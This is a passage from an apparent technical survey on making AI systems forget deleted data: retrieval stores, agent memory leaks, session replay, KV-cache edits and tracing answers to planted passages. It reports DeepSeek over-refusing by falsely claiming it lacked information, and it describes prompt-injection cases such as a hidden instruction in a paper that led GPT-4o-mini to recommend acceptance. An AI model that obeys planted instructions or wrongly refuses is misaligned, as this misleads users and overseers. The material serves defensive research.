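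The database holds 54.6 million entries, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Geri Halliwell – Famous For – Spice Girls". An administrator deletes an entry to make the model forget that fact. The developers tested this mainly with overall scores. For example, switching off the whole database lowered a factual accuracy score by about 19 points. If the model still correctly answers a question about a deleted fact, an overall score can't show whether the fact is in the weights after all or the search found it elsewhere.

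Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separated these explanations by asking each question under three conditions:

1. The database is intact and retrieval is on.
2. The fact is gone from the database and retrieval is on.
3. The fact is gone from the database and retrieval is off.

Let o be the correct answer to a question about fact f, and let Y be the model's answer after the deletion, with retrieval on or off. The audit then scores

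L(f) = 1 if Y(off) = o, and 0 otherwise

R(f) = 1 if Y(on) = o and Y(off) ≠ o, and 0 otherwise

L counts answers that came from the weights, and R counts answers the model could give only with the search. Each deletion removed the entry and every other entry that stated the same fact under other names, and the software checked that none was left.

One of the deleted facts was "United States – Capital – Washington, D.C." It came from a small database of countries that also contained rephrased entries leading to the same answers. With the database intact, the model can look up the entry and copy the capital from it. The model scored about 63 per cent on such direct questions.

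With the entry gone and retrieval on, the model still answered "Washington, D.C." The search returned a neighbouring entry, "Government of United States – Seat of Government – Washington, D.C.", which the deletion had missed because its subject and relation were both different from those of the deleted entry. With retrieval off, the model answered none of the 180 direct questions from this database correctly, so the answer could not have come from its weights.

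In another version of the database, the nearest remaining entry was "United States – Largest City – New York City", and the model replied "New York City". The deletion worked, but the model gave a confident wrong answer instead of the right one.

Raeesi and Roed ran the audit on the released database and on twelve small databases of their own, with four versions each for countries, politicians and sports. They asked about 2,038 facts in six prompt styles, for a total of 12,228 deletion tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with figures for the intact databases rounded.

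| Database | Database intact | Still correct after deletion, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|
| One plain entry per fact | 33 | 3.7 |
| Facts stored under alternative names | 33 | 6.2 |
| Similar entries with different answers added | 46 | 7.2 |
| Rephrased entries with the same answer added | 33 | 13.6 |
| Released database | 46 | 0.7 |

With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 14 of the 12,228 tests (0.11 per cent). The weights held almost none of the deleted facts, and nearly all the surviving answers came through the search. The style of the question made little difference, with 6.1 to 9.9 per cent of answers surviving across prompts.

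The 13.6 per cent figure understates the problem. The model answered only a third of those questions correctly before the deletion, so about two-fifths of its correct answers survived. The average also includes a database of politicians on which the model got almost nothing right even with every entry in place. Without that database, the figure rises to about 20 per cent. For the countries database alone, between 23 and 46 per cent of answers survived, depending on the prompt style.

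However, a search setting probably raised all these figures. If no entry was similar enough to the query, the software returned the closest one anyway. If it had returned nothing, fewer answers might well have remained after deletion, but Raeesi and Roed didn't vary the setting. The low rate for the released database is also uncertain because it comes from 100 of 54.6 million facts.

They propose two repairs. An administrator could delete every entry whose vector is within a set distance of the target's, or could store alternative wordings as pointers to a single record, so that one deletion removes them all. A distance wide enough to catch "Seat of Government" might also delete "Largest City" by mistake. Pointers avoid this problem, but someone must recognise that two wordings state the same fact when adding them to the database.

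The model in this audit has 382 million parameters and was built to hold few facts. Ordinary models learn facts without that restriction, so the 0.11 per cent figure doesn't apply to them. The finding about neighbours applies more widely, because any search by similarity can return a neighbour of a deleted entry. If the property company deletes the Hull lease, a rent schedule with the line "Hull, expires 2027" can supply the same date.

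### AfterDeleteBench: secrets that outlive the record

An agent's memory is harder to clean than a table of facts, because the agent also keeps summaries and notes that it made from earlier records. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested whether a secret can survive in this material. They ran each test on a matched pair of agents. One receives a message with an invented secret, such as a project code, and its software builds a summary of the memory and then deletes the message. The other goes through the same steps with a neutral message instead, so it never has the secret. Each agent is then asked for the code, and the result is

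gap = share of secrets recovered after deletion − share recovered by the agent that never had them

The agent without the secret shows what guessing would achieve. The comparison is also a practical test of exact forgetting.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recovered the secret after a single question in 68 per cent of 200 profiles, and in 64 per cent of another 200 built from held-out names and templates. The matched agents never produced a secret, so the gaps were 0.68 and 0.64. The model never recovered the secret in the quarter of profiles where it was spread over several records. It recovered the secret in 91 per cent of the remaining profiles in the first set and 85 per cent of those in the second.

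When the memory was flat, meaning it held only the original records and no summary, the gap was zero. The design nearly guarantees this, since the deleted record was meant to be the only copy. The design also partly explains the high figures. The "summary" was the full text of all the records joined together, whereas most summaries in real use leave things out. A complete copy of the secret therefore stayed in memory, and the model only had to read it out.

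A harder version of the test removed every complete copy of the secret, a code made of a region, a word and a number. The memory kept these three parts in separate records, along with the rule for joining them. The researchers ran the test on Qwen, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium, with 104 profiles of each kind. The table gives the percentage of codes recovered, with the figure for held-back profiles after the slash.

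| What stays in memory | Qwen | Mistral | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete code | 54 / 59 | 100 / 72 | 96 / 97 |
| Three separate parts | 82 / 62 | 99 / 86 | 92 / 92 |
| Two of the three parts | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Nothing derived from the deleted record | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

A search for the code would therefore have found nothing, although the models could still rebuild it 62 to 99 per cent of the time. The zeros for two parts mean only that the models couldn't give the whole code; they still revealed the region and the word in most replies. Qwen did better with the separate parts than with the complete code, which suggests that these rates depend on the memory's layout as well as its content.

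The last row shows the effect of a complete provenance record. The software looked up everything made from the deleted record and removed it. If a removed summary also had other sources, the software rebuilt it from those. Recovery fell to zero in every test of this method. Saleh and colleagues describe this as an upper limit, because their software recorded every source of every summary. An agent that paraphrases an old note without recording its source would leave a copy that this method can't find.

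The tests also show how an audit can miss a leak. In one set-up, the scoring software checked a different field from the one the models had been told to use for their answers. Mistral and Phi-3 both scored zero, although the secret appeared in about three-quarters of their replies. Automated deletion checks should therefore search the whole reply.

The study used small models, invented codes and a simple memory, and it didn't measure how often an agent would have recalled each secret without any deletion. But it covers both ways of reading a store. The main test put the whole memory into the prompt, as in the long-context design. When the software instead retrieved only the half of the memory that best matched the question, the gaps were almost as large, at 0.67 and 0.60.

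### Real summaries and leftover files

The best figures on deletion from model-written summaries come from *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026). Xu and colleagues planted artificial secrets in long chat histories, had a model reduce the histories to key facts, and tried several ways of deleting the secrets. They scored what was left on a scale where anything above zero means that someone could still extract a secret. They report that deleting only the original messages left a score of 0.20 with Gemma 3 12B and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved these scores, and removing the secret from the messages, the summaries and their vectors brought them to zero.

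Derived records build up quickly. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Systems of this kind show the model related old memories each time it writes new ones, so a detail can pass from one summary into the next. A provenance record has to follow the whole chain, because the summary that still contains the detail may not have been written directly from the original message.

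The storage software keeps copies too. Deleted rows can stay in unused parts of a database file, deleted vectors can stay in the index, and backups keep the deleted records. The same researchers found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a widely used memory framework, writes the old text of a deleted memory into its history table. The model normally never sees these copies, so questioning the assistant won't reveal them. But anyone with access to the files can read them, and restoring a backup puts the deleted record back into use.

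Some memory systems can't delete information when a user asks them to in conversation. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested several systems. A-MEM can overwrite a note but not delete it, so it handled corrections well but kept most of the information users asked it to forget. Other systems can delete only the notes they find when they search for the request. A request to forget the Hull lease extension could miss the letter about "the premises", just as the manager's original question did. If the whole conversation is in the prompt, there is no store to edit, and the user depends on the model to follow the instruction.

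### Backflow from the weights into memory

Deleted information can also return to an agent's memory through a loop that *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls backflow. In the version most relevant here, somebody deletes a fact from the memory, but the model's weights still hold it. A later question prompts the model to state the fact, and the agent saves its answer as a new note.

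The earlier example about business tenants shows why this is hard to detect. After the company deletes the solicitor's letter, the model still draws on its weights to give a manager the outdated renewal rule, and the agent writes the rule into its notes. In the next session, the search finds the note, which now looks like company information. A provenance record would trace the note to the manager's conversation, not the letter, so a check for everything derived from the letter would miss it.

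To prevent this, Wang and colleagues delete records from both the memory and the model's weights. Their software first blocks the deleted records from retrieval and follows a dependency graph to find the summaries and notes made from them. Then it trains the model to respond to questions whose answers it should forget much as an untrained model would, while preserving its other answers. The software handles the memory first so that the deleted records can't influence the new training.

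The experiment tested this on II-Medical-8B, a medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries, by trying to make it forget 100 exam questions. The last column of the table shows how well an attacker could tell whether the model had trained on a question, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance.

| Deletion from | Accuracy on forgotten questions (%) | Accuracy on other test questions (%) | Attacker's score |
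|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 89.3 | 91.0 | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7 | 88.3 | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3 | 91.0 | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0 | 92.5 | 0.552 |

Deleting only from memory changed little, as expected if the model could answer most of the questions without the deleted entries. The 73 per cent is not a sign of exact forgetting, because a model that had never seen these questions would probably score around 90 per cent on them, about the same as on the other test questions. The training seems to have made the model unusually bad at the forgotten questions, and that weakness might reveal which ones somebody asked to delete.

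In a separate test, the agent stored some questions, used them, deleted them and searched for them again. Retrieval of the deleted items fell from 100 per cent to zero. This confirms that the deletion reached the store, but it does not show whether the agent would write the same facts again. Wang and colleagues report one case study of backflow but do not measure how often it occurs.

Lin and colleagues tested a related effect in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* They added a memory to each of the six models that had unlearned the ten invented authors, and the scores for those authors rose for five of the six. The largest rise was for Qwen3-8B after KL minimisation, from 16.8 to 30.1 per cent, and adding a search tool as well brought it to 36.9 per cent. This version of Qwen had forgotten the most when tested alone but recovered the most as a complete agent, so testing the model alone was a poor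 guide to how the agent would perform.

Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning had removed, but they also state that the memory contained no record of the forgotten authors. If so, the memory can't have supplied the facts directly. Related text in it may have prompted the models to use what was left in their weights, which would support the idea of backflow. Or the memory may only have helped the models write answers in the expected style, since the scores for the other authors rose even more, from 34.9 to 56.8 per cent on average. The agents couldn't add to their memory during the test, so the test didn't cover the step in which a fact returns to the store.

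AfterDeleteBench does cover that step, although the secret came from a surviving summary and not from the weights. After Qwen had recovered a secret, the researchers either let the agent save it or blocked the save, then asked again in a new session. Of 76 recovered secrets, the agent gave all 76 when it had saved them and 64 when it hadn't. Saving made little or no clear difference for Phi-3, and for Mistral it helped only slightly on the held-out profiles.

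The same study tried a filter that checks each new memory against a coded fingerprint of the deleted secret, so the filter doesn't have to store the secret. It blocked every attempt to save the secret code verbatim, but it didn't affect copies already in memory, and a reworded version would pass. So there is some evidence for each part of the loop, but none of these experiments measures how often an agent completes it.

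### When deletion from a store works

Deletion works best for a private document that arrived after the model was trained and that the company keeps as a flat record. Once someone deletes the document and its index entry, the model has no other source for its contents. Apart from backups and leftover files, the system is then as it would have been without the document. No method for removing facts from weights comes as close to exact forgetting.

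The Hull lease would meet this standard only if the assistant had made no notes or summaries from it. If it had made any, the company would need a complete provenance record to find them. The company would also have to rebuild any summary that drew on both the lease and other documents, because a summary with one remaining valid source may still contain the deleted date.

Provenance records don't help with near-duplicates that people created independently, such as the rent schedule. An external store has a practical advantage here because the company can search it using the text of the deleted lease and read the results. In the long-context design, leaving the lease out of the next prompt removes it just as completely, but finding the rent schedule among the other documents still requires a search.

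The remaining condition is that the model's weights hold no copy of the deleted information. They probably contain any well-known legal rule, but are unlikely to contain a lease unless someone has trained the model further on the company's archive. The company can check by asking the question with retrieval switched off or, in the long-context design, with no documents in the prompt. If the model still gives the old rule, the company will have to supply a current statement of the law as well as delete the documents.

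## Forgetting within a running session: a proof and its tests

Deleting the Hull lease from the store has no effect on an assistant that has already read it. While the session continues, the lease's text stays in the context window, the KV cache holds values computed from it, and the assistant may have used it in an answer, a plan or a summary.

The simplest remedy is to end the session. Reading doesn't change a model's weights, so an assistant without saved memory keeps nothing from a finished session, although the provider may retain a log. The next prompt can leave the lease out. But if an agent is halfway through a review of 400 leases, restarting may discard hours of results that have nothing to do with Hull and that the company would like to keep. The need to forget may also become apparent late, for instance when a security filter flags a malicious instruction in a web page twenty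 steps after the agent read it.

### The twin session

How much of a session has to be redone? Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, answer this with a short proof. They treat a session as a sequence of states. The state R(t) after step t includes the text in the window, the KV cache, working notes and unfinished plans. At each step something arrives from outside, such as a user's message, a document or the result of a tool call. If o(t) is what arrives at step t, then

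R(t) = F(R(t − 1), o(t))

where F stands for the model together with the software around it.

Suppose the session has T steps and the unwanted item first arrives at step τ. A twin session, with states R′(t), starts in the same state and receives the same inputs, except that the item is missing at step τ. Forgetting is exact if the real session ends in state R′(T). This rules out forgetting too much as well as too little, because the twin still has everything else.

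The two sessions are identical before step τ. They start in the same state and receive the same input at each step up to τ − 1, so F gives them the same next state each time. The real session has therefore already computed the first part of its twin, and the software can keep that part.

From step τ on, F computes each state from the whole of the previous one, which contains the item or something computed from it. Some later work may in fact be unaffected. To prove that, however, someone would have to trace the influence of individual tokens through the model, which current methods can't do reliably. Yao and colleagues therefore count everything from step τ on as affected. In the worst case, none of the twin's later states matches any state the software has stored, so the only way to reach R′(T) is to run F from R(τ − 1), one step at a time. That takes

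T − (τ − 1) = T − τ + 1

steps. No exact method that works only by reading stored states and running F can guarantee fewer.

In a 100-step session, forgetting an item that arrived at step 90 requires replaying 11 steps, while forgetting one that arrived at step 3 requires replaying 98, almost as many as starting again.

The bound is measured in steps rather than tokens, and some steps take longer than others. A model reads many tokens in parallel but writes them one at a time, so replay is faster when the software can feed in recorded text than when the model has to generate new text.

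Yao and colleagues built a method that reaches the bound, called selective replay:

1. The software uses a provenance record to find the step at which the item arrived and everything made from it afterwards.
2. It cuts the KV cache back to a saved point before that step.
3. It feeds in the later documents and tool results again without the item, and the model writes new answers, summaries and plans where the old ones depended on it.

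If the agent sent an email the first time, the software only simulates the sending during replay, so that nobody receives it twice.

### What the proof assumes

F must give the same result every time it starts from the same state and input. Ordinary servers don't guarantee this, even when the software always picks the most likely token, because they process requests from many users in batches, and the makeup of a batch can slightly change the arithmetic. *CoRun* (2026) reports that the usual way to remove this effect cuts a server's throughput by up to 74 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that such slowdowns may be why operators mostly reserve repeatable decoding for debugging and verification.

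Replay depends on reusing the KV cache, which is another source of variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran 80 tool-use tasks on two common open-source servers, one request at a time. With reuse between requests switched off, repeated runs matched in every token. Switching it on changed what the agent did in 36 to 91 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and server. The likely cause is rounding, because computing with and without reuse adds the same numbers in a different order. On a separate set of maths problems, individual answers changed, with no detectable net change in accuracy. So if a replayed session and a freshly computed twin give different answers, that alone doesn't show that the item survived.

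When decoding isn't repeatable, Yao and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only that the probabilities of the agent's future actions differ from the twin's by at most some small ε.

The proof also assumes that everything arriving after step τ stays the same, apart from the item itself. Software can usually arrange this for stored documents and for tools that it can reset to an earlier state, but not for people. Suppose the assistant reads the lease, answers 2027, and the manager replies that the company should then give notice in 2026. When the software replays the session without the lease, the assistant no longer gives a date, but it still receives the manager's reply, which now makes little sense and hints at the deleted date. The mathematics still holds, because the definition gives the twin the same messages, but the twin is not the session that would have taken place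 without the lease. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that replay doesn't cover human turns that would have been different. Replay also leaves near-duplicates such as the rent schedule in place.

Lastly, the agent must not have done anything irreversible outside the session after reading the item. For example, replay can't take back a letter already sent to a tenant. As Xu and colleagues point out in their survey of unlearning, an operator can correct an outside record afterwards, but that doesn't undo the disclosure.

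### Nine ways to forget, and what they leave behind

Yao and colleagues compared forgetting methods on scripted sessions made from three existing test suites. In 100 sessions from LongMemEval, the item to be forgotten was a personal fact supplied from the agent's memory. In 100 from ToolSandbox, it was an identifier returned by a tool. In another 80 from AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking and travel tasks, it also came from a tool result. The model then used the item in at least one turn, and often in a summary or plan as well. Each session ran until 12 turns after the item arrived, and half of those turns were unrelated to it.

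The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The three middle columns show the percentage of sessions in which the item later appeared in the agent's answer, its tool calls or what it wrote to memory. "Distance" measures how much the agent's choice of tool and arguments differed from the twin's, where 0 means no difference. The last column shows the average number of tokens the method recomputed.

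| Method | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox | AgentDojo | Distance | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86 | 100 | 97 | 0.37 | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86 | 100 | 97 | 0.37 | 36 |
| Tell the model to forget | 38 | 72 | 0 | 0.39 | 55 |
| Remove the source text only | 84 | 94 | 39 | 0.33 | 200 |
| Remove the source and everything derived from it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 36 |
| Remove matching words from the transcript and rebuild | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 220 |
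| Full reset without the item | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,235 |
| Full reset, reusing the cache before the item | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 202 |
| Selective replay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 133 |

Deleting the memory record had no effect, because the session no longer depended on it. On ToolSandbox, 98 per cent of the leaks after deletion were in tool arguments that determined where an action went, so the deleted item was still affecting what the agent did. Removing only the source text worked if the model had not yet produced anything from it. Once the model had produced an answer, a plan and a summary, between 33 and 97 per cent of sessions leaked, much as Saleh and colleagues found with stored summaries. Removing everything derived from the item stopped the leaks, but it also removed material that the twin would still have had in some form, and the agent then acted differently.

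The researchers also tried a prompt-injection filter that stops an agent from passing the item to outside tools as an identifier. The item still got out through free text in 92 to 100 per cent of cases. Such a filter restricts what the agent can do with the item but doesn't remove it from the session.

The final task on AgentDojo never called for the item, so the instruction to forget could appear to work perfectly there even if the agent still had the item. Yao and colleagues therefore asked the same agents six kinds of question in 30 sessions from each suite, including a direct question, a request to list what the agent knew, and the start of a sentence for it to complete. After an instruction to forget, at least one question drew out the item in every session of all three suites. Asking the agent what it had been told to forget drew it out in 87 to 100 per cent of sessions. With selective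 replay, none of the six kinds of question drew out the item.

The researchers also put every question to agents that had never seen the item, and dropped any question that produced false alarms. This check also led them to drop a language model they had tried as a judge, because it reported leaks in 34 per cent of clean sessions.

With repeatable decoding, the proof guarantees selective replay a perfect score, so the test mainly confirms that the software does what the proof describes. Replay matched the full reset token for token in all 450 runs when the researchers let the model choose tokens at random but fixed the random numbers.

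Selective replay recomputed 133 tokens, about nine times fewer than the 1,235 for a full reset. But a reset that reused the cache from before the item needed only 202, and common servers already offer that kind of reuse. Selective replay avoided the other 69 tokens by not rewriting turns unrelated to the item, and the researchers had told the software which turns those were. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that skipping these turns requires better attribution than their proof assumes. When every later turn depended on the item, selective replay and the cached reset recomputed the same number of tokens. An operator without a reliable list of unrelated turns should expect a token count closer to that of the cached reset.

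All three models in the study have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the sessions were far shorter than an archive of 800,000 tokens. The proof doesn't depend on model size, but the leak rates may.

### Telling newer models to forget

Tests on newer models suggest that instructions to forget remain unreliable. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* included a version with no memory system, in which the whole conversation, up to about 379,000 tokens, went into the prompt. On questions about facts that users had asked the model to forget, GPT-5.6-Luna responded correctly 27 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 54 per cent. DeepSeek achieved its score partly by refusing too much. It failed 81 questions about facts that nobody had asked it to forget, and in 66 of those it replied that it didn't have the information. A request passed only if the model forgot the right fact, kept the others and resisted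 several attempts to extract the answer. No requests passed with GPT-5.6-Luna, and 0.7 per cent did with DeepSeek.

Better recall doesn't seem to help models ignore material. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (2026) tested models on 2,000 conversations that contained material to ignore, and those with stronger memory were not correspondingly better at leaving it out. An experiment in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) may explain why. Models trained to reply that they had forgotten a given fact still worked out the answer internally, and switched to the "forgotten" reply only in the last layer. This resembles the result of the six questions, where the instruction made the model withhold the item but left it available.

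An instruction can also make a model abandon a conclusion that is still correct. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, gave ten open-weight models simple selection problems. The rule was to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After all the models had chosen correctly, the researchers withdrew the statement that candidate B had priority. Accuracy fell to 46.7 per cent when B was still the right choice because it had the highest score, but was 93.1 per cent when the right choice changed to another candidate. The models apparently tended to drop B along with the original reason for choosing it.

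The same could happen with the Hull warehouse. Suppose a letter and an email both give 2031 as the end of the lease, and the manager tells the assistant to disregard the email. The answer should stay the same, but the assistant may abandon it. Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised accuracy in such cases from 46.7 to 74.5 per cent. Telling them to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy in these cases by only 3.2 percentage points on average across four kinds of problem. A replayed session avoids this difficulty because the model never has to reason about a withdrawal.

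### Cutting the item out of the KV cache

Deleting only the item's cache entries avoids replay, but the item can still leak. Yao and colleagues tested this in 30 sessions from each suite, and the item leaked in 13 per cent of AgentDojo sessions, 63 per cent of LongMemEval sessions and 93 per cent of ToolSandbox sessions. The agent's actions were also further from the twin's than when nothing was removed, with a distance of 0.47 against 0.38.

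The paper attributes the leaks to the model having computed later cache entries while attending to the item. That can't be the whole explanation, because the cache also kept the agent's own answers and summaries, some of which repeated the item outright.

In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test, in which the model hadn't written anything yet. Two sentences in a long text gave different numbers for the same key. The researchers removed the earlier sentence and asked for the number. When they recomputed the cache for everything after the deleted sentence, Llama-3.1-8B always gave only the remaining number. When they instead cut the sentence's entries from the cache and closed the gap, it gave only that number in at most 3 per cent of cases. Most wrong answers to this kind of test contained extra numbers that came from neither sentence, so the cut seems to have damaged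 the model's reading of the text more than it exposed the deleted number. Leaks were clearer in a second test, which used passages that had misled the model about a document. About half the errors after a cut repeated the deleted passage's wrong answer.

Recomputing only part of the later text takes less computation but is inexact. In *PatchKV*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared old cache entries with correct ones after an edit in the middle of a prompt. Their similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was between 0.68 and 0.75 just after the edit and between 0.97 and 0.99 far from it. A few distant entries still mattered. Recomputing only the part near the edit gave the same continuation as full recomputation in 81 to 87 per cent of cases, and also recomputing the distant blocks that had received the most attention raised this to between 95 and 97 per cent.

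KVEraser instead replaces the deleted entries with trained ones. On the number test, it did as well as full recomputation. But when the deleted text was a malicious file with instructions for an agent to use a particular tool, the agent still chose that tool in 14 of 100 cases. Li and colleagues aim for the right behaviour rather than an identical cache, and the later entries still reflect the deleted text, so the method does not provide exact forgetting for a privacy request.

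In most systems an operator doesn't need these shortcuts. With an ordinary prefix cache, the server reuses the stored entries up to the first token that differs from the earlier prompt and recomputes the rest. If the property company removes a document from the middle of its 800,000-token archive and sends the prompt again, the server recomputes about 400,000 tokens, which costs roughly $3.20 at $8 per million. The recomputed entries contain no trace of the document, as long as the prompt doesn't include anything the model has since written about it.

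An operator should still check that a cache is empty after erasing it. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that a command for erasing the cache in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source server, reported success but left the contents in place. The researchers noticed only because the server also reported how many tokens each request had taken from the cache.

### A preference that the agent never mentions

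Most of these tests check whether the deleted item appears in what the agent writes. An agent can also act on an item without mentioning it, and Yao and colleagues designed a separate test for that. In this test, a user rules out one provider of a service and later withdraws the preference. The agent then has to choose between that provider and a nearly equivalent one. The researchers ran 30 such cases, each with the two options in both orders.

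Agents that had never seen the preference avoided the excluded provider 32 per cent of the time, so agents that had completely forgotten it should avoid the provider at about the same rate. Agents still avoided the provider 80 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the source text, and every time after the researchers deleted only the memory record or told them to forget. After selective replay, the rate was 32 per cent.

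No agent stated the withdrawn preference in any of these runs, so a test that searched the output for its wording would have passed every method. The agent's only visible output was the name of the other provider, which it was allowed to choose. Searching the agent's notes for the user's original words would also have been unreliable, because the model had paraphrased the preference there.

The researchers then added the excluded provider's name to the list of words to remove. Removing matching words from the whole transcript now lowered the rate to 35 per cent, close to the baseline, compared with 100 per cent under the earlier list. Removing them from the source alone left the rate at 80 per cent, because the agent's notes survived. Word-based removal can therefore work if it covers every derived record and somebody knows in advance which words to look for. That is often possible for a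 name or an account number, but usually not for an opinion or a reason for distrusting someone.

Xu and colleagues separate content residue, which someone can still read, from behavioural residue, which influences decisions. An auditor who wants to detect behavioural residue has to give the agent a choice that the deleted item would affect and compare its decisions with those of a session that never had the item. This test covered one kind of choice in 60 trials per method, so the 48-point gap is weak evidence of how strongly other deleted items would affect other agents. It does show that finding no trace of an item in a text search doesn't establish that the agent has forgotten it.

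### Retrieval, full prompts and compaction

A retrieval system that builds a new prompt for every question hardly has this problem, because each session is one question long. But if a fetched passage stays in a continuing conversation, it affects later steps just as a document pasted in by the user would.

Retrieval usually makes the repair smaller. A passage enters the session only when a search returns it, so deleting a document first retrieved at step 90 leaves the first 89 steps intact, and deleting one that was never retrieved requires no replay. The retrieval log also helps identify the step where a document entered. If the whole archive goes into the prompt at the start, τ is 1 for every document and the software has to replay all T steps, although it can keep the cache for the documents before the deleted one. This difference follows from the formula, but Yao and colleagues didn't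 compare the two designs.

Replay is harder when the agent ran searches, because without the item it might have searched for something else. The software then needs the store as it was at the time. If a search returned five passages and the company removes one, the proof's twin reads the remaining four. A twin whose store never contained that document would also read the sixth-ranked passage, because the search would have returned it in place of the removed one. A company that has to act as if it never held the document should rerun the search without it.

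Compaction makes forgetting harder in either design. Suppose an agent reads the lease at step 3 and its software compacts the session at step 50. The summary may include the lease's end date. If the summary is encrypted, as OpenAI's is, the operator can't look for the date and has to restore the session to a point before the agent read the lease. Long sessions also put more steps between an item's arrival and the request to remove it.

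That is possible only if somebody kept the original documents and messages from step 3 onwards. An operator who saved only the summary has nothing to replay and must start again or accept an inexact removal. So a system that can forget exactly mid-session needs a full log of what the agent read, including items that people may later want removed. After the replay, the operator must also delete the item from the log.

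## Tracing an answer back to planted text

Investigators have to find a harmful item before they can replay a session without it. They may start with only a wrong answer and a suspicion that someone planted a misleading passage in the documents. Researchers study this problem by planting such passages themselves, collecting the resulting wrong answers, and testing whether software can find the passages.

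These tests let researchers check attribution software against known correct answers, which they usually don't have. Nobody can say for certain which lease or letter produced an ordinary answer. But if a model gives an odd wrong answer only after researchers add a passage, the passage almost certainly caused it. Precision is the share of flagged passages that the researchers had planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that the software flagged. Planted passages are probably easier to trace than honest mistakes, because they strongly favour one particular answer.

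### Searching a long prompt

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, cut the prompt into passages of 100 words and search for the K passages that contributed most to the wrong answer, usually with K set to 5. A prompt of 12,800 words has 128 passages, and the search then runs as follows:

1. The software divides the passages into 8 groups of 16 and scores each group's contribution to the wrong answer.
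2. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores and discards the rest.
3. It splits each remaining group in half and scores the ten halves.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until five single passages remain.

This takes five rounds and scores 48 groups. Doubling the prompt's length adds only one round, although the model also processes more text in each run.

TracLLM runs the search with three kinds of score and keeps each passage's highest result. The first is computed by giving the model a group of passages on its own, the second by removing the group, and the third by estimating Shapley values as groups are added in 20 random orders. For the Shapley estimate, TracLLM averages only the largest fifth of a group's gains. If one planted passage states a false fact and another tells the model to rely on it, each helps only when the other is already in the prompt, so averaging over every order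 would hide much of the effect.

The team proved that the search with Shapley values finds every planted passage if K is at least the number of planted passages and the wrong answer appears either exactly when all of them are present or exactly when at least one is. Real models meet the second condition only roughly.

TracLLM needs many runs of the model. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use attention weights instead, with two changes to a plain average. They count only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, because the weights on the others are mostly noise. They also score random samples of the prompt, each containing 40 per cent of the passages, because several planted passages with the same message divide the model's attention between them. With 30 samples, the score of passage s is

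score(s) = (1/30) Σ e_b(s)

where e_b(s) is the average attention from the answer to those five tokens in sample b, or zero if the sample leaves the passage out.

The AttnTrace paper compares both methods with older ones on Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, the prompts were long documents averaging between 10,600 and 18,400 words, with a misleading instruction inserted at five random places. In the other, each prompt held 50 passages retrieved from a store that contained five planted passages for each question. The table gives the range over three datasets for each test.

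| Method | Long documents: recall (%) | Seconds | Retrieved passages: recall (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 13–18 | 182–464 | 24–34 | 19–33 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 60–70 | 362–648 | 74–83 | 102–180 |
| AT2 | 71–76 | 2.5–4 | 61–66 | 1–2 |
| Each passage alone | 77–83 | 4–5 | 75–87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 77–84 | 359–645 | 79–89 | 96–144 |
| AttnTrace | 78–85 | 19–44 | 89–96 | 6–9 |

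On the long documents, TracLLM had a precision of 94 to 98 per cent and AttnTrace 96 to 99 per cent. Their recall was lower, mainly because some instructions were split across two passages, so there were often more than five passages to find. Leave-one-out failed because when one planted passage was removed, the others could still produce the same answer.

Testing each passage alone took a few seconds and did almost as well as TracLLM, because each planted passage could usually produce the wrong answer by itself. TracLLM is worth the longer running time when planted passages produce the wrong answer only in combination. With two such passages, testing each one alone found 14 per cent of them in long documents and 36 per cent among retrieved passages, while TracLLM found 95 and 91 per cent.

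Providers of closed models don't release attention weights, so AttnTrace uses attention weights from a small open model given the same prompt and answer. For answers written by GPT-5, Llama-3.1-8B found 92 per cent of the planted passages in long documents and 97 per cent in retrieved text. Llama's weights can't prove which passages GPT-5 used, but a removal test can. Removing the five flagged passages reduced the share of cases in which GPT-5 gave the planted answer from 60 per cent to zero for long documents, and from 42 per cent to 4 per cent for retrieved text. A company that rents its model can therefore run this kind of trace itself.

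AttnTrace also tests a real research paper with a hidden instruction asking AI reviewers for praise. GPT-4o-mini recommended accepting the paper. The trace took 36 seconds on 18,350 words and ranked the passage containing the instruction first.

Neither study tested a context close to the size of the property company's archive, which has about 600,000 words. The archive wouldn't fit in Llama-3.1-8B's window of 128,000 tokens, and neither would even one of AttnTrace's samples, which would be 320,000 tokens each. An investigator would need a tracing model with a much longer window, or would have to search the archive in parts and possibly miss passages that work together.

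### Searching a store

A store can hold millions of passages, far too many to score one by one. But a passage can affect an answer only if the search returns it, so a planted passage has to resemble the question. An investigator can therefore start with the passages the search ranks highest.

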